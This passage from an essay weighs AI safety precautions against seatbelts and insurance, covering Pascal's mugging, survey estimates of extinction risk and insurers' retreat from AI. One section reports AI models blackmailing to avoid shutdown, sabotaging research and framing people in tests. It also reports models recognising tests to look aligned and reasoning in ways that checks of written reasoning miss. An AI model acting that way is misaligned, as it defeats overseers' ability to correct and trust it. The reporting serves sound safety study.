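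In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the climbing example fits badly with a pause, the main measure people argue for. A pause would hold the climber where she is. In the calculation above, if AI stopped becoming more powerful this year, the first disaster would kill 10,000 people whenever it came. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't conclude that developers should be reckless, and they mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow. Their argument counts more against modest precautions, such as the alignment research that people usually compare to home insurance, because those let AI keep becoming more powerful.

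Another participant admitted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, but added that developers were rushing ahead without any promising methods. If so, withholding such methods won't stop them. This answers the worry that safety work encourages faster development, but not the worry that it merely postpones the first disaster.

Cappelen and Hawthorne have since suggested, with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, that people who want a lasting ban on advanced AI should treat accidents as warning shots and use them to win support. On this view, an accident is a reason to stop building advanced AI, whereas car makers learned from accidents to build better cars. In a reply to critics, the three also argue against relying on alignment, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with people's.

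### Has anyone measured an AI seatbelt?

The best measurements so far are of training that makes models behave better in tests. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In one set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

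They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much text it reached about 1%. They then tried quite different examples, conversations in which an AI advised a user who had an ethical dilemma. These worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

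One model's rate of misbehavior in three kinds of fictional situation fell from 22% to 1%. That is a cut of about 95%, twice as large as the seatbelt's effect on deaths. Whether it makes an AI catastrophe less likely depends on how far the improvement carries over to untested situations.

Some safety training carries over to situations it didn't cover. The model trained to give ethical advice also did best on a broader set of automated checks, while training on close copies of the original tests brought no such improvement. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar pattern from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that documents about misbehaving AIs made models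 behave worse and that documents about well-behaved ones seemed to help.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had tests for whether a fix worked, and no such test exists for whether a superintelligence would turn against people.

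Unlike a crash-test dummy, an AI model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it, so its test results can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour was 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

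By December 2026, Lindsey was writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods did carry over well in earlier experiments on older models, but developers can't yet count on that. Lindsey also warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble may miss more of them.

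AI developers therefore have precautions with measured effects on behaviour, but none with a measured effect on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure how well seatbelts prevent deaths by using crash records to compare how many belted and unbelted people die. They have no similar data linking results on a blackmail test to the chance of extinction. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that current models aren't capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, that their checks can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

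An AI equivalent of the seatbelt would need tests that a model can't recognise, and evidence that what works on today's systems still works on much more capable ones. The more a safety measure costs, the stronger that evidence should be. The advice training used about 3 million tokens (word fragments), which is tiny by industry standards, so it could be worth doing even if only a little of the benefit carried over. A pause of several years would cost far more, and its effect on the risk is also unmeasured.

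## Whether a small probability is enough to justify precaution

Some people who want costly AI precautions answer doubts about whether the precautions would work by arguing that even a tiny chance of saving everyone's life is worth paying for. But the same argument would justify paying almost anyone who claims to be able to save the world.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if God exists, because a believer gains heaven if he is right and loses only some time and effort if he is wrong. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky and Bostrom with Pascal's mugging, a version in which the reward is finite. In Bostrom's story, which Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a man tells Pascal that he has magical powers and offers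 him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet.

Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if he gives the promise a 1-in-100-quadrillion chance of being true, the expected reward is ten happy days, which is worth more than his wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the man can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

The trick works on anyone who multiplies values by probabilities and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. Petra Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that will certainly save one person with one that has a 1-in-10<sup>26</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>27</sup> people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so the usual rule favours it, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough payoff can outweigh any certain benefit, however small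 the chance of getting it.

Refusing a Pascal's mugger also makes practical sense. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* gives the example of con artists who claim to be aliens in need of vast resources. If everyone paid them, the world's economy would collapse and nothing would be left for a real alien, so the sensible response is to ask for evidence.

### The charge against AI safety

In *Rules for Robots*, a policy paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel argues that some advocates of AI regulation use the threat of extinction as "a sledgehammer to shut down any debate". They reason that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the remotest chance of extinction. Because stakes that large can justify nearly any expense in a cost-benefit calculation, Broughel instead wants advocates to demonstrate empirically that the problem exists and to prove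 that their solution would work.

Broughel does accept strict oversight when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also grants that society may get only one chance to respond to an existential risk.

Broughel's demand for evidence that a solution works is reasonable, especially when the solution is expensive. His demand to demonstrate the problem is harder to meet, since nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance. He expects early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse. Some trouble has appeared since he wrote, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers, but people still disagree about whether it is a sign of anything so severe.

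### Everyday precautions against remote risks

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, replies that people routinely guard against very unlikely disasters, and no one accuses them of falling for Pascal's mugging. He proposes one in a million as a cautious dividing line. A risk at least that likely deserves ordinary consideration, though it may still not be worth preventing.

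His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, or about once in 200,000 two-hour flights (Lewis puts the risk on a typical flight somewhat higher). Even so, airliners are designed to fly on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Any single briefing or training session reduces the risk by much less than one in a million, because a pilot who skipped it would nearly always land safely anyway.

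Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and engineers keep collapses this rare through many checks that each make little difference. Lewis puts the odds of a "planet killer" asteroid hitting Earth at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet most people are glad that astronomers are looking. In his voting example, the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with more than ten million voters is below about one in a million, yet people who vote for everyone's benefit don't seem irrational.

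Lewis admits that society may spend too much on some of these precautions. If so, he says, the mistake is that the benefits don't cover the costs, and the way to show this is to calculate both. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI risk just because a catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the benefits of any particular AI precaution cover its costs. Airlines, by contrast, know that a plane can land on one engine because pilots have done it many times.

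The probabilities that people defend for AI risk are much higher than one in a million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and occasionally 99%. The paper's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people routinely reason about chances of that size.

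Price argues that the greater the potential damage, the lower the probability needed to take a risk seriously. Taken alone, this principle sets no minimum probability. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, which carried seven people. With eight billion people at stake, a chance of about one in 114 trillion would give the same expected loss of life, and a mugger could lower the bar further by threatening more people. Price calls this objection reasonable and says that any practical response must rely on the experts who raise the concern. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

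### The chance of making a difference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that replies like Price's rely on the wrong probability. ("P(doom)" means the chance of an AI catastrophe.) In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

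If a danger is very likely but paying a stranger has only a minuscule chance of averting it, it still makes sense to refuse to pay. Any precaution should be judged by how much it reduces the risk.

For a seatbelt, this means the chance that the belt saves your life, which is smaller than the chance of a fatal crash. On a ten-mile trip in America today, the belt has about a one in 20 million chance of saving your life. This is far below Lewis's one in a million, but the belt is still worth wearing because putting it on takes so little effort.

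A donation to AI safety research probably has an even smaller chance of making a difference. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and a $1 billion research programme would lower it to 4.9%. A $1,000 gift pays for a millionth of the programme, so it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. With eight billion lives at stake, the gift would save eight lives in expectation, at $125 each. Even if the programme were a thousand times less effective, each life would cost $125,000 to save, a small fraction of the $10 million that American officials use as the value of a life.

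Broughel objects to this kind of apparent bargain. Nobody has measured what such a programme would achieve, and when the calculation includes eight billion lives, almost any guess will justify the gift. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a further problem, the optimizer's curse. A donor who compares many speculative projects will tend to choose one whose benefits they have overestimated, and the more speculative the projects are, the larger the overestimate is likely to be.

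A leading AI company can reduce the risk much more than a donor can. If its systems account for one percentage point of the risk and stricter testing would halve that, the testing has a one-in-200 chance of averting a catastrophe. The chance falls to one in 2,000 if a rival is 90% likely to build the same dangerous system anyway. A government can bind every company in its territory. If those companies account for half of the 5% risk and new rules would halve their share, the rules have a one-in-80 chance of averting a catastrophe. All these inputs are guesses, but they show how the chance of averting a catastrophe can differ by a factor of millions among people who agree that the risk is 5%.

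In the discussion of his post, Thornley accepts that a high risk is enough reason for the world or the American government to act, since few dispute that they could make a real difference. One reader had pointed out that most arguments about AI risk are about what actors of this size should do. That is fair, but even if a government can reduce the risk, a particular law might not.

Thornley also thinks that an individual's chances are high enough, because anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is weak because almost everyone else is also that close, including people who want the opposite.

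An intervention can also make a catastrophe more likely. A reader observed that the stranger in the story either helps or does nothing, whereas people in AI safety think that some respected projects in their own field are increasing the danger. The reply was that anyone considering the work should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one. Broughel similarly argues that a pause might hold back careful developers and give rogue states or terrorists the advantage. If the government's rules had a 1.25% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of causing one in this way, they would reduce the risk by only 0.75 percentage points overall.

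*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response to the original puzzle, modelled on the objection that Pascal's wager ignores other gods. If Pascal takes one fantastic offer seriously, he should also consider that another stranger might reward him for keeping his wallet. At such tiny probabilities, he can't tell which is more likely. A government weighing a pause can at least look for evidence, such as how far behind the less careful developers are. A donor with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping may be closer to Pascal's position.

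### A gamble that happens only once

Some people may doubt that expected loss is a good guide here, because a driver makes tens of thousands of trips and an insurer holds many policies, but the first development of superintelligence is a single event.

Averages are more informative when gambles repeat. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 gains $50 on average, but a person who plays once has an even chance of losing. Over a hundred tosses, the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300. An insurer relies on the same effect when it charges a premium slightly above the expected loss.

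Drivers and people who insure their homes can't expect a precaution to help them eventually just because they repeat it. A seatbelt that has a one-in-20-million chance of saving a driver's life on each trip has about a one-in-500 chance over 40,000 trips, so nearly all drivers will never need theirs. A homeowner who faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of fire each year has only about a 5% chance of a fire in fifty years. A driver would still have no reason to leave the belt off on the last trip before giving up driving, because the benefit and inconvenience of wearing it would be the same as on any other trip.

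Repetition therefore can't be what makes these precautions sensible, and its absence isn't a good reason to ignore a 1% risk from AI. Societies also face more than one danger. If they took a hundred independent precautions, each with a 1% chance of averting some disaster, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. By contrast, even if Pascal received a new offer every second, he would wait about three billion years, on average, for a genuine one.

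Because crashes and fires happen repeatedly, drivers and insurers can estimate the odds by counting past cases. Nobody can do this for the arrival of superintelligence, so estimates of its risk are less reliable, but being uncertain about a probability is different from being confident that it is tiny.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he says, people will needlessly take gambles that are very likely to leave them "poor and on death's door".

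Kosonen retells a story that shows how this can happen. A devil offers someone with one year to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. He then repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten for another small reduction in the chance of survival. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of survival is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>. Anyone who stops must at some point turn down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% reduction in that chance. A threshold for ignoring probabilities therefore prevents the ruin, but it also makes a tiny change in probability matter enormously.

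Philosophers who would ignore small probabilities disagree about how small they must be. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists three proposals. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people didn't worry about. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different ones.

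| Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of AI catastrophe | Count it | Count it | Count it |
| One in 2,000 (the company with a likely rival) | Count it | Count it | Count it |
| One in a million (Lewis's line) | Ignore it | Ignore it | Count it |
| One in 20 million (a belt on one trip) | Ignore it | Ignore it | Count it |
| One in a billion (the $1,000 gift) | Ignore it | Ignore it | Count it |
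| One in 100 quadrillion (Pascal's mugger) | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |

A 1% risk is above all three thresholds, so none of them justifies ignoring it. A one-in-a-million risk is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but so is the chance that a seatbelt will help on a single trip, which suggests that those two thresholds are too high.

The result also depends on how someone divides up the risk. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a 1-in-100 risk per century equals a one-in-5.2-billion risk per minute. Someone who used Buffon's threshold could ignore the danger in every minute and so never guard against it. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it daily for eighty years would have about a one-in-five chance of being seriously hurt.

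Kosonen considers a version that avoids this problem by ranking all possible outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the unlikely extremes. Human extinction would still count, even if improbable, provided there was a large enough chance of something worse. But people who follow this rule can end up paying for things they could have kept for free.

Another version ignores any sufficiently unlikely situation in which your own action would matter. This captures Thornley's worry, and Kosonen thinks it is the strongest objection she considers to working on existential risk. In reply, she supposes that an asteroid is heading for Earth and a million launchers could fire at it, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a hit. If all of them fire, the chance that they all miss is about one in 22,000. But an operator who followed Buffon's rule would see that a single launcher was very unlikely to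 matter and save the cost of firing. If every operator did the same, the asteroid would hit Earth.

A reader of Thornley's post made the same argument about AI safety: many contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk even if each is tiny. This is a good reply when the contributions do add up, as they do with the launchers. But if all the researchers are pursuing an approach that can't work, even their combined efforts won't reduce the risk.

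Kosonen considers the wider debate about fanaticism unresolved. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) takes a middle position: it seems at best optional to prefer a tiny chance of a vast payoff to a modest certain one. In his theory, the uncertainty already present in the world usually makes the option with the higher expected value the only rational choice, but it does so less readily when that value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. This would explain why people can refuse the mugger and still have to take a 1% risk seriously.

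How someone arrived at a probability may matter as much as its size. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggested that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves attention if it is based on good astronomical data, whereas a probability someone more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis replied that people who find the arguments about AI outlandish should lower their estimate, perhaps a great deal, and take the lower figure at face value. Dividing the 5% estimate by a thousand, for example, leaves a risk of one in 20,000. A precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would have a one-in-200,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is too small for Buffon but five times Lewis's one in a million.

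## Estimating the risk without accident records

The 5% risk in these calculations is the median answer to a survey question, whereas an insurer estimates fire risk by counting fires.

An actuary calculates an insurance premium by multiplying the frequency of claims by their average size and adding a margin for expenses, reserves and profit. Suppose the owners of 200,000 similar houses made 1,000 fire claims last year, averaging $50,000 each. The frequency is 0.5%, so the expected cost is $250 a house, and a margin of $100 makes the premium $350. A thousand unrelated claims are enough to estimate that frequency reliably.

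An actuary can put an upper limit on a risk even from a record with no claims. If 1,000 houses go a year without a fire, she can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.3% per house. But humanity has only one planet to observe. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would show, with the same confidence, only that the yearly risk was below 26%, assuming the risk stayed constant.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. One of his examples of risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but about the same share bursts every year, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone starting an unusual business has no group of similar cases to calculate from and must rely on judgement.

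*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. We can name extinction as an outcome, but we can't list all the ways AI might cause it. An estimate built from imagined scenarios therefore leaves out any that nobody imagined, whereas a count of house fires includes fires whose causes nobody had thought of.

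### What people use instead

The 5% figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

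People usually quote the median, but an expected loss depends on the mean. Someone who trusted all 1,321 researchers equally would use the mean, 16.2%, which makes any precaution that removes a fixed share of the risk worth three times as much as the median does. Most of that difference comes from a minority who gave high answers.

The wording also matters. AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the gap must come from the wording or from differences between the groups. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to framing. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an organiser of a 2022 forecasting tournament recalled their surprise at how much the answers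 to a survey of the public depended on whether people gave percentages or odds.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

Some of the highest recent estimates come from people who work on AI. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, backed his concerns. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams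 of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, unless governments regulate AI or developers agree to slow down.

| Source of the estimate | Risk | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | By 2100 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | By 2100 |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey (median) | 5% | No time limit |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey (mean) | 16.2% | No time limit |
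| Hubinger | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | None stated |
| Williams | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The estimates in the table are hard to compare because they cover different periods and sometimes different outcomes. Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Williams's is about 33% a year.

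Williams's figure is more useful for judging a precaution because his condition makes it an estimate of the risk without one. The survey answers presumably reflect whatever precautions each researcher expected. A researcher who expects strict regulation may give a low figure for that reason, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called his own estimate of 10% to 20% a wild guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it alongside LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%.

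AI models' estimates of the risk vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys. Treating them as further evidence would therefore partly count the same human guesses twice.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

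In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate the probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence. Scientists can sometimes work from a theory, as they do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events like this one.

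An estimate of extinction risk is hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction this decade and another gives 10%. If people survive, the result will fit both forecasts, and if they don't, nobody will be left to compare them. There is only one case. If there were a hundred similar but independent cases, the first forecaster would expect about one disaster and the second about ten, so the record would show whose estimate was closer.

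Forecasters have a record on other questions about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026. That is consistent with a 60% forecast, but the solution came much sooner than most of these experts seem to have expected. This is a reason to distrust their timing, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on how hard advanced AI is to control.

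Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody knows an objective probability but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities and policy. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't make any single estimate reliable enough to justify spending a large amount on safety.

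A better reply is that governments have to decide, since leaving AI alone is also a decision. The political argument also applies to developers, because those who build superintelligence would impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

Officials can also avoid choosing a single estimate by calculating how much a precaution would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. At $10 million per statistical life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so a $1 billion research programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 80 million. Even if the total risk were one in 10,000, the upper end of LeCun's estimate, the programme would need to remove one part in 8,000 of it.

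A precaution that cost $10 trillion would have to lower the risk by one in 8,000 to be worth it. That is only a four-hundredth of a 5% risk, but it is more than the entire risk LeCun estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters much more for expensive precautions than for cheap ones, where the harder question is whether they reduce the risk at all.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a strong motive to estimate risk accurately because they lose money when they get it wrong, and many now want to exclude AI from their coverage. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. One proposed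 exclusion would rule out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

Companies can still buy some cover. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. But the specialist policies that Allen describes pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed.

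The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against standard criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. It found three main problems: the largest possible loss is too high, the average loss is too high, and customers know much more about how they use AI than their insurers do. Allen's examples of losses range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An actuary who averaged such cases would have little idea how large the next claim might be.

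Insurers also worry that many losses will happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Pooling gives them little protection when every customer relies on the same model. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover, also can't examine Anthropic's Mythos model, because Anthropic has restricted access to it over its hacking abilities. Allen quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's conclusion that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", a distinction Knight drew a century ago.

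Most of the AI risks that insurers are excluding have nothing to do with extinction, so the exclusions don't prove that insurers consider AI too dangerous. They are worried about lawsuits over false statements, biased hiring, copyright and bad advice. Many existing policies already cover some of these losses, as EconoFact points out, and insurers will be able to price them better as claims accumulate. Cyber insurance became an established product in the same way, after large data breaches had supplied several years of claims. But actuaries can't use claims about chatbots, however many there are, to estimate how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

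According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The warning is about the possible size of the loss and doesn't indicate how likely such an incident is.

Investors might help estimate the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Buyers of such a bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think it is. Under the proposal, developers with poor safety practices would pay a higher rate. This method could work for a disaster that most investors would survive, but it would fail for extinction, because investors who would die along with everyone else have no reason to demand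 extra interest for the chance of losing their money, however likely they think extinction is.

### Pricing what has never happened

Carpenter wants the American government to copy its terrorism exercise for AI. Each year, the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers estimate their losses. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and blow it up over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Estimated losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

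A scenario exercise for AI would be cheap and probably useful. Writing a detailed scenario can reveal that a hospital has no paper records or that a power company can't run its grid by hand. But the exercise assumes that the attack happens, so it estimates the size of a claim but not its frequency, and people already know how large the loss from extinction would be.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to estimate the frequency too. One team would imagine disasters, and underwriters working independently of that team would estimate the probability and cost of each. Over many rounds, the team would imagine more of the possible disasters, making the estimates more complete. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the underwriters to curb excessive pessimism by giving little weight to implausible stories. That may be optimistic, because psychologists have found that adding detail can make a story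 seem more likely even though it makes the story less likely. The underwriters would also be judging disasters unlike any they had seen, and nobody could check their judgements.

To set the fees in his proposed government programme, Trout would have officials ask AI developers and independent experts how likely a given disaster is for a model of a given size. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee, and paying respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

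Under this method, each person gives an answer and predicts what others will answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 10% will put the risk above 5%, and 20% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus based on the logarithm of 20/10. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each respondent should expect an honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

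The method encourages experts to answer honestly, but honest answers can still be wrong. Officials also have to decide how to combine the answers. If they got the same spread of answers as the 2023 survey, a fee based on the mean would be three times as high as one based on the median. Nate Soares has proposed a similar charge, which he calls apocalypse insurance.

Insurers might reduce the danger even without knowing how likely an accident is. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurers have sometimes inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and customers may become less careful once insured. Trout concludes that AI insurance would work best if the law required developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual insurer like the one Dattani proposes.

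Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Private insurers wouldn't cover American nuclear plants at a price operators could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government helps cover the cost of accidents. Officials set the fees for this protection by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so, as Trout points out, operators didn't pay less for taking more care.

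The precedent shows that a government can settle who pays without knowing how likely an accident is. But Congress passed the Act to make it easier for companies to build reactors. Allen favours a government backstop for AI for much the same reason, to speed up its adoption. Bengio has called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model because he hopes it would force developers to be careful. Allen replies that the model doesn't fit AI well. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI into millions of business processes.

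Engineers later estimated the odds of a nuclear accident without waiting for a long record of them. In 1975 an American government study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted, when American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2%. AI researchers are in a worse position, because they have no failure rates for the parts of a superintelligence.

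### Acting without trusted odds

Insurers usually charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. Laure Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurance professionals to price cover against fires, floods and hurricanes. The insurers charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when it was precise. For floods and hurricanes, they charged most when experts disagreed, as experts do about the risks of AI.

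Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $300,000 house burning down this year at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 100. An insurer who trusts them equally would average their estimates to get a risk of 0.55% and an expected loss of $1,650. If she fears that the second expert is right, she may charge closer to $3,000.

That extra charge protects the seller, and it doesn't follow that society should pay extra for AI precautions. A buyer who dislikes unknown odds may be willing to pay more for fire insurance, because the policy covers her loss whichever expert is right about the odds. But nobody knows how much a pause in AI development would lower the risk, so a person who dislikes unknown odds has reason to be wary of the pause as well as the danger.

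Another approach, known as maximin, is to ignore the odds and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed strictly, it would rule out almost any journey, since the worst outcome is death. Sunstein defends a limited version for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Research on AI safety fits these conditions fairly well, but a long pause in AI development might require giving up too much.

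The economist Martin Weitzman made a more mathematical argument in 2009, about climate change. He showed that scientists should take extreme outcomes much more seriously because they have limited evidence about how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If a quantity follows a bell curve, someone who knows its average and spread exactly would give a result ten standard deviations above the average a chance of about one in 10<sup>23</sup>, but someone who has estimated both from only four observations, and knows nothing else, should give it about one in 700.

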